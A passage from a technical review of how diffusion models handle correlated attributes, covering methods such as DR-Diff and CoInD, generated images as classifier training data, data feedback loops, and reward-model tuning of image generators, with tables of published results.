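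They also argue that the original model doesn't need cross-fitting, because training draws fresh noise each time. This is doubtful, since Kaiser and Kollmann found that denoisers make smaller errors on their training images than on new ones. The difference $\varepsilon - e$ in the pseudo-target will therefore understate the original model's error on new images.

### What the DR-Diff experiments show

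The first tests used two artificial datasets of 5,000 points each, with conditions that rarely occur together. One is a set of clusters in two dimensions, and the other is a spiral sheet, or Swiss roll, placed in ten dimensions. Sakurai and Yamanishi requested rare combinations and measured how far the generated points were from the true ones, using a Wasserstein distance averaged over one-dimensional projections. The table gives median distances, and lower is better.

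| Method | Clusters | Swiss roll |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.734 | 4.785 |
| Original model with guidance | 1.555 | 4.080 |
| Weighted training from scratch | 0.698 | 3.770 |
| DR-Diff | 0.719 | 3.661 |

DR-Diff performed about as well as weighted training from scratch. It used 40 epochs of fine-tuning, a fifth to two fifths of the length of the original training. The original model already did well on the clusters, which left little room for improvement. Guidance made the cluster results much worse by pulling samples towards the common combinations.

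The researchers then replaced the weights with random numbers between 0 and 1.9. On the Swiss roll, the median improved from 4.570 to 4.225, a gain of 8%, compared with 23% for the estimated weights. The random weights average close to 1, so this run is nearly the same as continuing ordinary training. The larger gain with estimated weights is good evidence that the weighting itself helps.

These experiments used $\eta = 1$ and capped the weights at 1.9 to stay within the limit. The same settings would work poorly on the face dataset, where, by the formula above, the squared error would fall to 22% for the majority cells but only to 81% for the minority cells. A smaller step with uncapped weights would avoid this, but the experiments didn't test it.

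The rare combinations were also extreme, and one lay where the training data had practically no points, despite the requirement that every combination occur. The model could still produce sensible results there because its conditions included continuous quantities with training examples at nearby values. A two-category label such as "man" or "woman" has no intermediate values.

The real-data tests use student records and text instead of images. LSAC contains records of 21,791 law students, and the task is to predict who passes the bar exam. Jigsaw contains 405,130 online comments, which Sakurai and Yamanishi converted into lists of 768 numbers, and the task is to recognise the toxic comments. They used DR-Diff to generate more examples like those a classifier had got wrong, then fine-tuned the classifier on the generated examples.

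On LSAC, the original classifier wrongly predicted a pass for 89.7% of the white students who failed and 38.5% of the other students who failed. DR-Diff reduced this gap from 51 to 44 percentage points. Duplicating the misclassified students reduced it to 31 but lowered accuracy slightly more. On comments that mention Black people, DR-Diff reduced the gap in false alarms from 8.2 to 4.6 points. A standard reweighting method reduced it to 0.3, but the classifier then caught only 25% of the toxic comments in that group, compared with 40% for DR-Diff.

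All these results come from single runs. They also lack a comparison with examples generated by the original model, so the improvement may come from having more data of any kind. They do not show that DR-Diff would produce better photographs of old women.

### CoInD

CoInD needs the same labels but makes a stronger assumption, which lets it address missing combinations as well. It penalises the gap that a training correlation opens between the score for "old woman" and the combined scores for "old" and "woman". With $s(x_t, \varnothing)$ for the score without labels, Gaudi and colleagues add

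$$L_{\text{CI}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| s(x_t, C_1, C_2) - s(x_t, C_1) - s(x_t, C_2) + s(x_t, \varnothing) \big\|^2$$

to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. If the two attributes are independent given the image, the penalty is zero.

In the square of average faces, the separate scores from correlated data combined to give (0.1, 0.1) under heavy noise, while the average old woman is at (1, 1). The squared gap is $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$, compared with 0 for uniform data. To reduce this penalty, the network can remove male traits from its representation of "old" and young traits from its representation of "woman".

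The model can also reduce the penalty by ignoring the labels, since four identical scores cancel out. Gaudi and colleagues observed this when they made $\lambda$ very large. They recommend choosing $\lambda$ so that the two losses have similar influence. They used $\lambda = 1$ in most experiments but $\lambda = 100$ for the celebrity faces.

Each training step needs four extra noise predictions, one for each term in the penalty. With more than two attributes, CoInD picks a random pair at each step, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the number of attributes. The theory behind the loss suggests adding the square roots of the two terms, but on the digits with missing pairs, that version reached 23.44% when the separate scores were combined, compared with 52.38% for the plain sum.

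The penalty applies only to combinations in the training data. If old women are missing, it acts on the other three cells and thereby fixes what the model should produce for the fourth:

$$s(\text{old, woman}) = s(\text{old, man}) + s(\text{young, woman}) - s(\text{young, man}).$$

Here, the untestable assumption from the example with three observed clusters is that ageing changes women's faces in the same way as men's.

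The next table gives conformity scores, in per cent, for joint sampling (all labels at once) and marginal sampling (separate scores combined).

| Training data | Joint, standard | Joint, CoInD | Marginal, standard | Marginal, CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, uniform | 99.98 | 100 | 98.15 | 99.99 |
| Digits, unequal frequencies | 99.98 | 99.98 | 86.10 | 99.95 |
| Digits, missing pairs | 33.14 | 68.82 | 7.40 | 52.38 |
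| Shapes3D, uniform | 100 | 100 | 83.75 | 95.31 |
| Shapes3D, missing combinations | 95.88 | 99.57 | 51.56 | 91.10 |
| CelebA, no smiling men | 2.51 | 8.63 | 10.55 | 8.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned without smiling men | 56.57 | 58.57 | 14.19 | 49.15 |

CoInD almost completely repaired marginal sampling when the frequencies were unequal. It also made unrequested attributes more varied. For the digit 4, the entropy of the colours rose from 1.71 to 2.63 bits, still below the 3.0 bits of the training images.

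CoInD's accuracy on digit and colour pairs missing from the training data varied widely around the average. It generated some pairs correctly more than 90% of the time and others almost never. Certain colours failed with many digits, possibly because they are easily confused with neighbouring colours.

The results for faces are much weaker. Over 90% of CoInD's attempts at smiling men failed, and its score for marginal sampling was slightly lower than the standard model's. Training a separate model for each attribute did better, at 24.20%. Gaudi and colleagues nevertheless describe CoInD as outperforming the alternatives, and it did so on image quality. Its Fréchet inception distance from real photographs of smiling men was 43.76, compared with 95.41 for the standard model and 80.40 for the separate models. A convincing picture of an unsmiling man would lower this distance without counting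 as a success, which may explain why CoInD did well on only one of the two measures. Increasing the weight on the smile during sampling produced wider smiles without adding long hair or earrings, so CoInD separated smiling from gender to some extent.

The gain for Stable Diffusion is more impressive, but there CoInD mainly kept fine-tuning on incomplete data from degrading the model's existing ability to generate smiling men. This is useful for companies that adapt large models to small datasets, but it is different from generating a combination that the model was never trained on.

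CoInD needs a fixed list of attributes and must be retrained to add a new value. This makes it hard to apply to open-ended prompts, where nobody can list in advance everything a user might combine.

### Choosing a remedy

The table compares what each method requires and where these studies tested it.

| Method | What needs labels | Missing pairs | Cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's filter correction | Examples of unwanted images, but no personal attributes | Not covered | A small classifier and weighted training | Web dataset with hundreds of millions of images |
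| Importance weighting by attribute | All relevant attributes of every image | Not covered | Full weighted training for each target, with a smaller effective sample | 5,000 artificial points |
| DR-Diff | All relevant attributes of every image | Not covered | 20–40% of the original epochs, with two networks running | 405,130 comments, as lists of numbers |
| CoInD | All relevant attributes of every image | Covered if the attributes combine as assumed | Four extra noise predictions per training step | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on celebrity faces |

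For the face dataset with 250 old women, the easiest first step is to request "old, woman" and inspect the images. If they are good, choosing the gender at random for each request is enough to balance the output. If they are poor, weighting or DR-Diff may help. Photographing more old women would also help, and it would add variety that weighting cannot.

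## What happens when generated images become training data

A developer with too few photographs of old women can generate images of them and add these to the training set. Generated images also enter training sets by accident, because people post them online and others collect them. Either way, the next model learns from the combinations of attributes that the generator produced, including the wrong ones.

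Most experiments with generated training images train a classifier instead of another generator, because a classifier's accuracy on real photographs is easy to measure. For confounded data, researchers usually report worst-group accuracy. They split the test images by label and correlated attribute, then report the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. One common test is Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A classifier that looks only at the background does well on most of these images but misclassifies a duck in a forest.

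### Changing the bird and keeping the background

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, turn majority images into minority ones. Their method, Diffusion Driven Balancing, has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the confounded data and select the images in each class with the lowest loss. These mostly belong to the majority, such as landbirds over land.
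2. Learn a made-up word for each class. Training on 20 to 40 images adjusts the word's text vector until "a photo of a [word] bird" helps a frozen Stable Diffusion model to reconstruct birds of that class.
3. Outline the bird with LangSAM, a network that finds the object named in a text prompt.
4. Add noise only inside the outline and remove it using the other class's word. A landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest.
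5. Discard the edits that failed.
6. Retrain the classifier on the real images and the remaining edited ones, with extra weight on the edited ones.

For step 4, let $z_0$ be the compressed image and $M$ a mask that is 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere. The noisy image is

$$z_t = (1-M)\odot z_0 + M\odot(a_t z_0 + s_t\varepsilon),$$

so the background stays as it was.

An edit has to pass two checks in step 5. The original classifier's probability for the old class must fall below its average for that class's training images. The pixels inside the outline must also contribute enough to the score $f$ of the new class. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the edited one, their contribution is

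$$\rho = \sum_{k} M_k\,(x'_k - x_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha .$$

Without the mask, this sum would equal the whole change in $f$.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also tested the method on hair colour in CelebA, where few blond people are men, and on MetaShift, where dogs tend to appear with benches and bikes, and cats with beds and sofas. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

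| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, balanced | Worst group, no discarding | Average, original | Average, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| CelebA | 42.2 | 85.8 | 81.7 | 96.0 | 87.3 |
| MetaShift | 67.0 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 73.9 | 81.3 |

The gains for the worst group are large, but on CelebA the average error rose from 4.0% to 12.7%. Selecting images by loss also worked poorly there because dark-haired men and women are about equally common. Of the 12,000 dark-haired people selected, 5,125 did not belong to the intended majority. When the researchers chose how many blond men and dark-haired women to add, worst-group accuracy rose to as much as 87.1%.

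A simpler method, which retrains only the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of real images, reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 72.8% on MetaShift. Generated images therefore had a clear advantage only on MetaShift. However, the simpler method needs attribute labels for the images it retrains on, while Diffusion Driven Balancing uses them mainly to choose its settings.

In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) take images that a classifier got wrong, keep the region that misled it, and use Stable Diffusion to redraw the rest to match the true label. Training with these generated images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 77.9%. Giving the misclassified real images more weight instead raised it to 86.4%, and adding generated images to that raised it only to 88.3%. On MetaShift, which has just 1,664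 images, adding generated images to the reweighted real ones raised it from 66.2% to 78.4%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps little when the dataset is large.

Edited images can also introduce a new spurious correlation. Diffusion Driven Balancing puts almost every generated bird on a background that is unusual for its class. A classifier could learn to predict the class from the background, and to reverse that prediction when the bird has the texture of a generated image. This rule would work on the training set but fail on a real photo of a duck in a forest.

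*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a classifier learns from artefacts in generated images. The method edits bird images to change only the background, compares each image before and after editing to find the altered pixels, and penalises the classifier if its score depends on them. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.2% without edits, 71.4% with edits, and 80.7% with edits and the penalty. The penalty also gives the classifier information about which pixels are background, so the 9.3-point gain from adding it doesn't show how much harm the artefacts had done.

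### Generating a combination that was missing

Gaudi and colleagues had a harder problem, because their training photographs included no blond women. They generated 20,000 faces, with equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and hair colour, and trained a classifier on these faces alone to recognise blond hair. One set came from an ordinary diffusion model and another from CoInD, whose training loss pushes the attributes towards independence.

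| Training data for the classifier | Overall accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, ordinary training | 87.0 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Real photographs, a method for unseen combinations | 93.0 | 85.7 | 73.3 |
| Faces from an ordinary diffusion model | 90.0 | 79.6 | 55.8 |
| Faces from CoInD | 84.1 | 84.0 | 80.7 |

The ordinary diffusion model generated a blond woman in only 41% of attempts, yet training a classifier on its faces raised worst-group accuracy from 4.0% to 55.8%. Examples of the missing combination apparently helped even though many were wrong. CoInD succeeded in 85% of attempts, and its faces improved the classifier further.

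Gaudi and colleagues attribute the lower overall accuracy with CoInD to a trade-off between realistic images and independent attributes. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't favour common groups, was also slightly lower than with the best method using real photographs. Whether the synthetic faces are the better choice therefore depends on how much accuracy on the worst group matters. Generating these faces also relies on CoInD's assumption about how attributes combine, which happens to work well for hair colour.

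### Medical images from other hospitals

In medicine, images of some groups are scarce, and collecting more requires patients and specialists. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues trained diffusion models on medical images with their diagnoses and, in some cases, the patient's sex or the hospital. They then generated equal numbers of images for each group while keeping the original frequency of each disease, and trained diagnostic classifiers on the real and generated images together.

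- On tissue samples from an unfamiliar hospital, generated images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5% relative to plain training. The improvement over colour changes alone was 3.2%, so the colour changes by themselves must have improved accuracy by about 44%.
- On chest X-rays from another institution, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking) rose by 5.2% relative to the baseline. The gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%.
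- On skin photographs, at most 100 training images came from the under-represented sex. Sensitivity to high-risk conditions rose by 63.5% relative to the baseline on a dataset from Australia.

The skin result is less surprising than it looks because the diffusion model had already been trained on unlabelled images from Australia, so the domain was new only to the classifier. This is a useful form of adaptation, since hospitals can often supply unlabelled images, but the result doesn't show how well the method would work in a clinic that contributed none.

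Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, partly replicated the X-ray result. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 68,000 X-rays and their reports from one source, MIMIC-CXR. They then generated 565,154 images by pairing each report with every combination of sex and four racial or ethnic groups. They used other networks to check whether the images matched the requested sex, race and age, and discarded a prompt after repeated failures. The table gives the AUROC for recognising diseases.

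| Test images | Real only | Real and generated, mixed | Generated first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (same source) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing real and generated images, as Ktena and colleagues had done, helped on three of the four outside datasets and made no difference on VinDr or on the original source. Training on generated images first and real ones afterwards improved every result. A plausible reason is that training on real images last can correct what the classifier learned from flaws in the generated ones.

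The generator probably made sex and race more obvious than they are in real patients, which might be such a flaw. The checking networks recognised the requested sex in 100% of generated X-rays and the requested race in 98%, compared with 97% and 95% for real X-rays. Discarding images that failed the check would have made these traits even more obvious.

### Newer generators, worse training sets

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better-looking images make better training data, using thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the prompt. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each set of 100,000 pictures and tested it on real photographs. They repeated the procedure with 100,000 real photographs as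 a baseline.

| Source of training images | Released | Accuracy on real photographs (%) | Accuracy on new images from the same source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | August 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 | January 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
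| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The oldest model produced the most useful training set and the newest produced the least useful, although the decline in between was uneven. Object detection and segmentation gave similar results. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures did not fail to learn, because it recognised new Qwen-Image pictures almost perfectly (last column). Those pictures must therefore be easy to classify and unlike real photographs.

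Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of variety. They used CLIP features to compare real and generated images on coverage and density. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby, and density counts how many generated images lie close to real ones. Many of the models whose images made poor training sets had high density and low coverage, so they produced the most typical goldfish or teapot over and over. Newer models tended to centre the object against a blurred or plain background.

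The researchers also attribute the gap between real and generated training data partly to unrealistic texture. The gap narrowed when they reduced all images to depth maps, which keep shapes and remove surface detail. It was widest for a classifier that sees only 9×9-pixel patches.

The autoencoder causes some of the damage to fine detail. Passing the real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder before training lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 70.5%, and FLUX's autoencoder lowered it to 70.6%. This loss of about 2.5 points explains little of the accuracy gap between generated and real training data. Because the two autoencoders lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, they don't explain the decline from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.

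Adamkiewicz and colleagues' design can't isolate the effect of aesthetic tuning on what they describe as the newer models' collapse towards an attractive style, because the models also differ in training images, captions, text encoders, architecture and size. Tuning towards a reward model can reduce variety, but measuring how much it did so here would require comparing the same model before and after tuning.

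Three pairs among the thirteen models come close to such a comparison for distillation, which trains a copy of a model to generate images in a few steps. Accuracy fell from 30.5% for Stable Diffusion XL to 10.3% for its distilled version, from 28.2% to 15.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and from 19.3% to 16.1% for FLUX. Changing a finished model can therefore make its images much less useful for training, even if aesthetic tuning plays no part.

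Prompts also matter. Replacing class names with detailed descriptions of real photographs improved accuracy, especially for models that had done poorly. The prompt "goldfish" leaves the background, angle and lighting to the model. Older models vary these details more by default, whereas newer ones need prompts that specify the variety. More detailed descriptions barely improved texture, so prompting fixes only part of the problem.

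This may be why generated X-rays worked much better. A classifier that Moroianu and colleagues trained only on generated X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.756 on images from the original source, close to the 0.772 of a classifier trained on real images, and it outperformed that classifier on three outside datasets. Their prompts came from real radiology reports and so had the variety of real patients, and their generator had learned from the same kind of image. They also used eight times as many generated images as real ones.

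### When a model's output returns to its training set

Generated images could also train the next generator, whose images then train another. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses when bias stays limited in such a loop. In each round, the dataset gains $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model. A new model then learns from all the data collected so far.

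Their condition is consistent calibration. On average, the bias in the model's output must be within $\delta$ of the bias in its training data, whatever associations that data contains. If this holds, the bias of every later model stays within

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

of the original human data, however many rounds follow.

The limit is easy to derive from the point at which the bias stops growing. Suppose the training data has drifted by $b$, so the model's output has drifted by $b+\delta$. New human data has no drift and makes up $m/(m+k)$ of the additions. The training data is then stable when

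$$b = \frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta,$$

and the output's drift $b+\delta$ equals the limit above. With $\delta$ at 1 percentage point and four generated examples for every human one, the bias can grow by at most 5 points. With 99 generated examples for every human one, the limit is 100 points and offers no protection.

Whether $\delta$ is small depends on how the model chooses its output. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of ambiguous photographs of healthcare workers, of whom two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors. A model that always picks the most likely label labels everyone a nurse, so the next dataset contains too many nurses, whereas a model that samples labels in proportion to their probability keeps the ratio at two to one. In their experiments, language models trained on their own output became more toxic and repetitive, but much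 less so when they sampled their words than when they searched for the most probable text.

An unguided diffusion model samples in this sense, but classifier-free guidance pushes it towards typical images. In the idealised face example, guidance at $w = 1$ squared the odds that an "old" face was male. Suppose that half of the new "old" faces in each round came from such a generator and half were real, and that 95% of the real ones were men. The training set would settle at about 97.5% men, but only about one in 1,500 of the generator's old faces would be a woman. A steady supply of real images stops the drift in the training set, but it does not make the generator's output less skewed.

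The theorem also requires the inputs to keep their original distribution. This is reasonable for software that tags people's photographs, because the tags hardly influence which photographs people take. An image generator's inputs are prompts, and users' prompts differ from training captions, so the limit may not hold for the pictures that users post.

### Replacing part of a dataset once

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, measured the effect of a single round of training on generated images. They took 2.8 million captioned web images and replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of them with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the original captions. They trained OpenCLIP, an open CLIP-type model, on each version of the dataset and compared how well it found pictures of different groups of people.

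As the share of generated images in the training data grew, the effect on bias varied. The gap between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed in two of the tests, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. About half of the tests showed no clear trend.

Captioning models gave equally mixed results. The researchers removed all explicit references to skin tone from the captions, then tested how much better a classifier could guess skin tone from a model's captions than from captions written by people. For one model, this advantage rose from 1.1 to 3.1 points when generated images replaced all the real ones in its training data. For another, it was 2.2 points both before and after. Caption quality fell only slightly as the share of generated images rose to 80%, then dropped sharply at 100%, so even a small share of real photographs was valuable.

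Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of a uniform trend. The original data was already skewed, with about ten times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people in its validation set, so similar biases in the generated images changed little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also often blurred faces in groups, which hides gender and age from a model trained on those images. They warn against relying on this second effect, since better generators will produce clearer faces.

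These results are compatible with Taori and Hashimoto's bound, which limits how much bias can grow but doesn't imply that it will. After one round, a generator that meets the calibration condition can add at most $\delta$ to the bias, even if its images replace the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues also kept $\delta$ small by reusing the original captions, many of which specify who is in the picture. Seshadri and colleagues had likewise found little amplification when they used training captions as prompts.

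Training on generated images would be harmful if it combined short prompts, strong guidance and many rounds with few new photographs. Chen and colleagues tested none of these conditions, and they trained retrieval and captioning models on the generated images, not another generator. Their finding therefore applies to a dataset contaminated with generated images only once, with captions that still describe real pictures.

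## How preference tuning fails when outputs leave the reward model's data

Image generators also learn from people's judgements about which generated images are better. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most of the open models ranked on LMArena, a website where users vote between pairs of generated images, have had some preference tuning. People usually prefer the tuned models' images. But the tuning uses a score that estimates people's judgements, and the score becomes less reliable as the images become less like the ones people judged.

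### The distribution that tuning aims for

A reward model learns from people's choices between images for the same prompt. It usually gives each image $x$ for a prompt $c$ a score $r(x,c)$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(x_1 \text{ beats } x_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x_1,c)-r(x_2,c))}}.$$

A difference of 1 means people choose the higher-scoring image about 73% of the time. The formula uses only score differences between images for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for the prompt "a fly" would fit the comparisons equally well. PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS, with versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3) are widely used reward models.

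Developers can use the score to fine-tune the generator by backpropagating the score's gradient through the last denoising steps to the network's weights. They can also leave the weights unchanged and either adjust the starting noise of a single picture or generate many pictures and keep the one with the highest score.

Fine-tuning for the score alone would, if it succeeded completely, produce nothing but the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With $p_{\text{pre}}$ for the original model's distribution and $\alpha$ for the strength of the penalty, they maximise

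$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[r(x,c)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}).$$

To find the best $p$, define

$$p_{\text{tar}}(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid c)\; e^{r(x,c)/\alpha},$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives $\alpha \ln Z(c) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{tar}})$. The term $\alpha\ln Z(c)$ doesn't depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is zero only if $p = p_{\text{tar}}$. Tuning therefore aims for the original distribution with each image's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\alpha}$ and then rescaled.

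Suppose raters compared pictures from an old generator with pictures from a newer one. The newer pictures were better, and they also had more blurred backgrounds, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues observed in newer models. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to add a point for a blurred background even when two pictures are equally good. If a generator blurs half of its backgrounds before tuning and $\alpha = 0.5$, tuning multiplies the odds of a blurred background by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.4$, which raises the share from 50% to about 88%. If it already blurs 90% of them, the share rises to about 98.5%.

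| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | 50:50 becomes | 90:10 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62:38 | 93.7:6.3 |
| 1 | 73:27 | 96.1:3.9 |
| 0.5 | 88:12 | 98.5:1.5 |
| 0.25 | 98:2 | 99.8:0.2 |

A stronger penalty reduces the shift but does not correct the reward's error. A one-point reward difference that reflects real quality has the same effect on the odds as the spurious point, so raising $\alpha$ weakens both equally.

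The penalty also gives rare kinds of image little protection. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the KL divergence is 0.33 for a 50:50 starting split but only 0.06 for a 90:10 split, even though the minority then loses 85% of its share. In the face dataset, a perfectly trained model draws one woman in every 20 "old" faces, and a spurious reward of one point for men would reduce that to about one in 140. Classifier-free guidance can raise the odds in a similar way, but a user can turn guidance down, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself.

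### Scores that rise while pictures get worse

Reward hacking occurs when the reward model's score rises without an improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. The reward model learned to add a spurious point for blurred backgrounds from the comparisons themselves. Further errors appear when tuning produces images unlike any in the comparisons, because the reward model's training did not determine their scores. Optimisation makes these errors worse because it selects for high scores whatever their cause, and so favours images that the reward model overrates.

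Reward models can fail on unfamiliar images even before any optimisation. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built reward models from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained them on about 800,000 comparisons from the HPDv3 dataset. A version trained only on clean images predicted people's choices in 74.4% of new HPDv3 pairs but only 59.2% of pairs from the earlier dataset HPDv2, where guessing would give 50%.

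Their remedy was to add diffusion noise to both images in a pair and train at all noise levels. Noise hides some of what people based their choice on, so the same difference in scores should count for less. At noise level $t$, with noise variance $\sigma_t^2$, the model's probability of predicting the choice correctly is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{2\,(2\sigma_t^2 + 0.01)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $r_1$ is the chosen image's score and $r_2$ the other's. Accuracy on HPDv2 rose to 82.1%, while accuracy on HPDv3 barely changed, at 75.0%. A test on familiar data would have missed a difference of 23 points on unfamiliar data.

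Direct noise optimisation (DNO) raises the score of a single picture by changing a frozen generator's noise in small steps. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) used DNO to raise the aesthetic score for the prompt "an image of a fly", and the high-scoring result no longer showed a fly. When they rewarded darkness, a prompt for a white cat produced an almost black picture with no cat.

DNO already has a safeguard, which keeps the noise close to what the generator expects. Zhai and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their method, MIRA, instead penalises change in the distribution of pictures. If $z_0$ is the original noise and $z$ the adjusted noise, the ideal loss is

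$$-r(x_0,c) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_0\mid z,c)\,\|\,p(x_0 \mid z_0,c)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing this divergence for images is impractical, so MIRA replaces it with $S(z_0) - S(z)$, where

$$S(z) = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\,\|s(x_t \mid z,c)\|^2$$

adds up the squared size of the score at each denoising step.

The difference $S(z_0)-S(z)$ is a questionable replacement for the KL divergence as a measure of drift. A KL divergence is never negative, but this difference can be, which turns the penalty into a bonus. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values they measured to sampling error. Two very different pictures could also have the same $S$.

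CMMD, a separate measure that compares two sets of images by their CLIP features, gives better evidence that MIRA reduces drift. Zhai and colleagues generated 900 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a reference, 20 for each of 45 animal prompts. After optimisation for the aesthetic score, the CMMD distance from this reference was 0.281 for DNO's images and 0.063 for MIRA's. MIRA also reached lower aesthetic scores, so part of its advantage may come from optimising less. Comparing the two methods at the same score would settle this.

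In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons on the animal prompts. On the larger model Stable Diffusion XL, with HPS version 2 as the reward and more varied prompts, MIRA won only 55.8%. The generator, reward and prompts all changed between these studies, so it isn't clear which of them reduced the advantage. When each method had the same computing time, MIRA won 53% of comparisons against generating 50 pictures and keeping the best, and 38% against DAS, which steers several candidate pictures at once.

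### Early stopping, several rewards and limits for each prompt

The simplest protection is to stop tuning before the images deteriorate, but the developer needs a way to tell when to stop. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with their own reward model for 150 steps and monitored PickScore, which they did not use for tuning. Both scores rose together. With much longer optimisation, Liu and colleagues observed unrequested objects and a drift in style.

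Scoring outputs with a second reward model that isn't used in tuning can reveal errors in the first, but only errors that the two models don't share. If both learned to favor blurred backgrounds, both scores will rise as the backgrounds blur.

Combining several rewards relies on the same kind of disagreement. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned a model solely to raise its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and ICT, another score related to prompt-matching, by 6.2%, but two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. A weighted sum of all four would have penalized those declines, but developers have to find suitable weights by trial and error.

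Ba and colleagues argue that weighted sums leave a deeper problem in place. Tuning methods often minimise a loss of the form

$$C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x),$$

where $R_k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ their weights and $C$ a constant target for all prompts. The highest score that a good picture can reach differs between prompts. If good pictures of a fly reach at most 0.7 and good pictures of a sunset 0.95, a target of 0.9 demands a score for the fly that only a flawed picture could get. For the sunset, it is lower than necessary.

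This argument doesn't quite fit the formula. The gradient of the loss doesn't contain $C$, so changing the target doesn't affect tuning. A constant target would matter in a loss that is smallest at the target, such as squared distance. The loss above has no stopping point for any prompt, and a limit for each prompt would add one.

The method that Ba and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Generate 50 images per prompt with the original model and score them with all four reward models.
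2. Keep the images on the Pareto front, which are those that no other image matches on every reward and beats on at least one.
3. During tuning, pull the scores of new images towards this front. Optimal transport decides which score moves to which point, so that the total distance is small.
4. At intervals, let GPT-4o check for early signs of damage. If it finds any, drop the reward model responsible and return to an earlier version of the generator.
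5. Continue with the remaining reward models, and use the best of the newly generated images as targets.

GPT-4o dropped the reward models CLIP and HPS and kept ICT and HP, which were more accurate at predicting people's choices. Accuracy was about 88% for ICT and HP, 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. However, ICT and one of the two test datasets come from earlier work by the same lead author, so the comparison may favour ICT.

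The next table compares images from tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with images from the original. All figures are percentages of images.

| Tuning method | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
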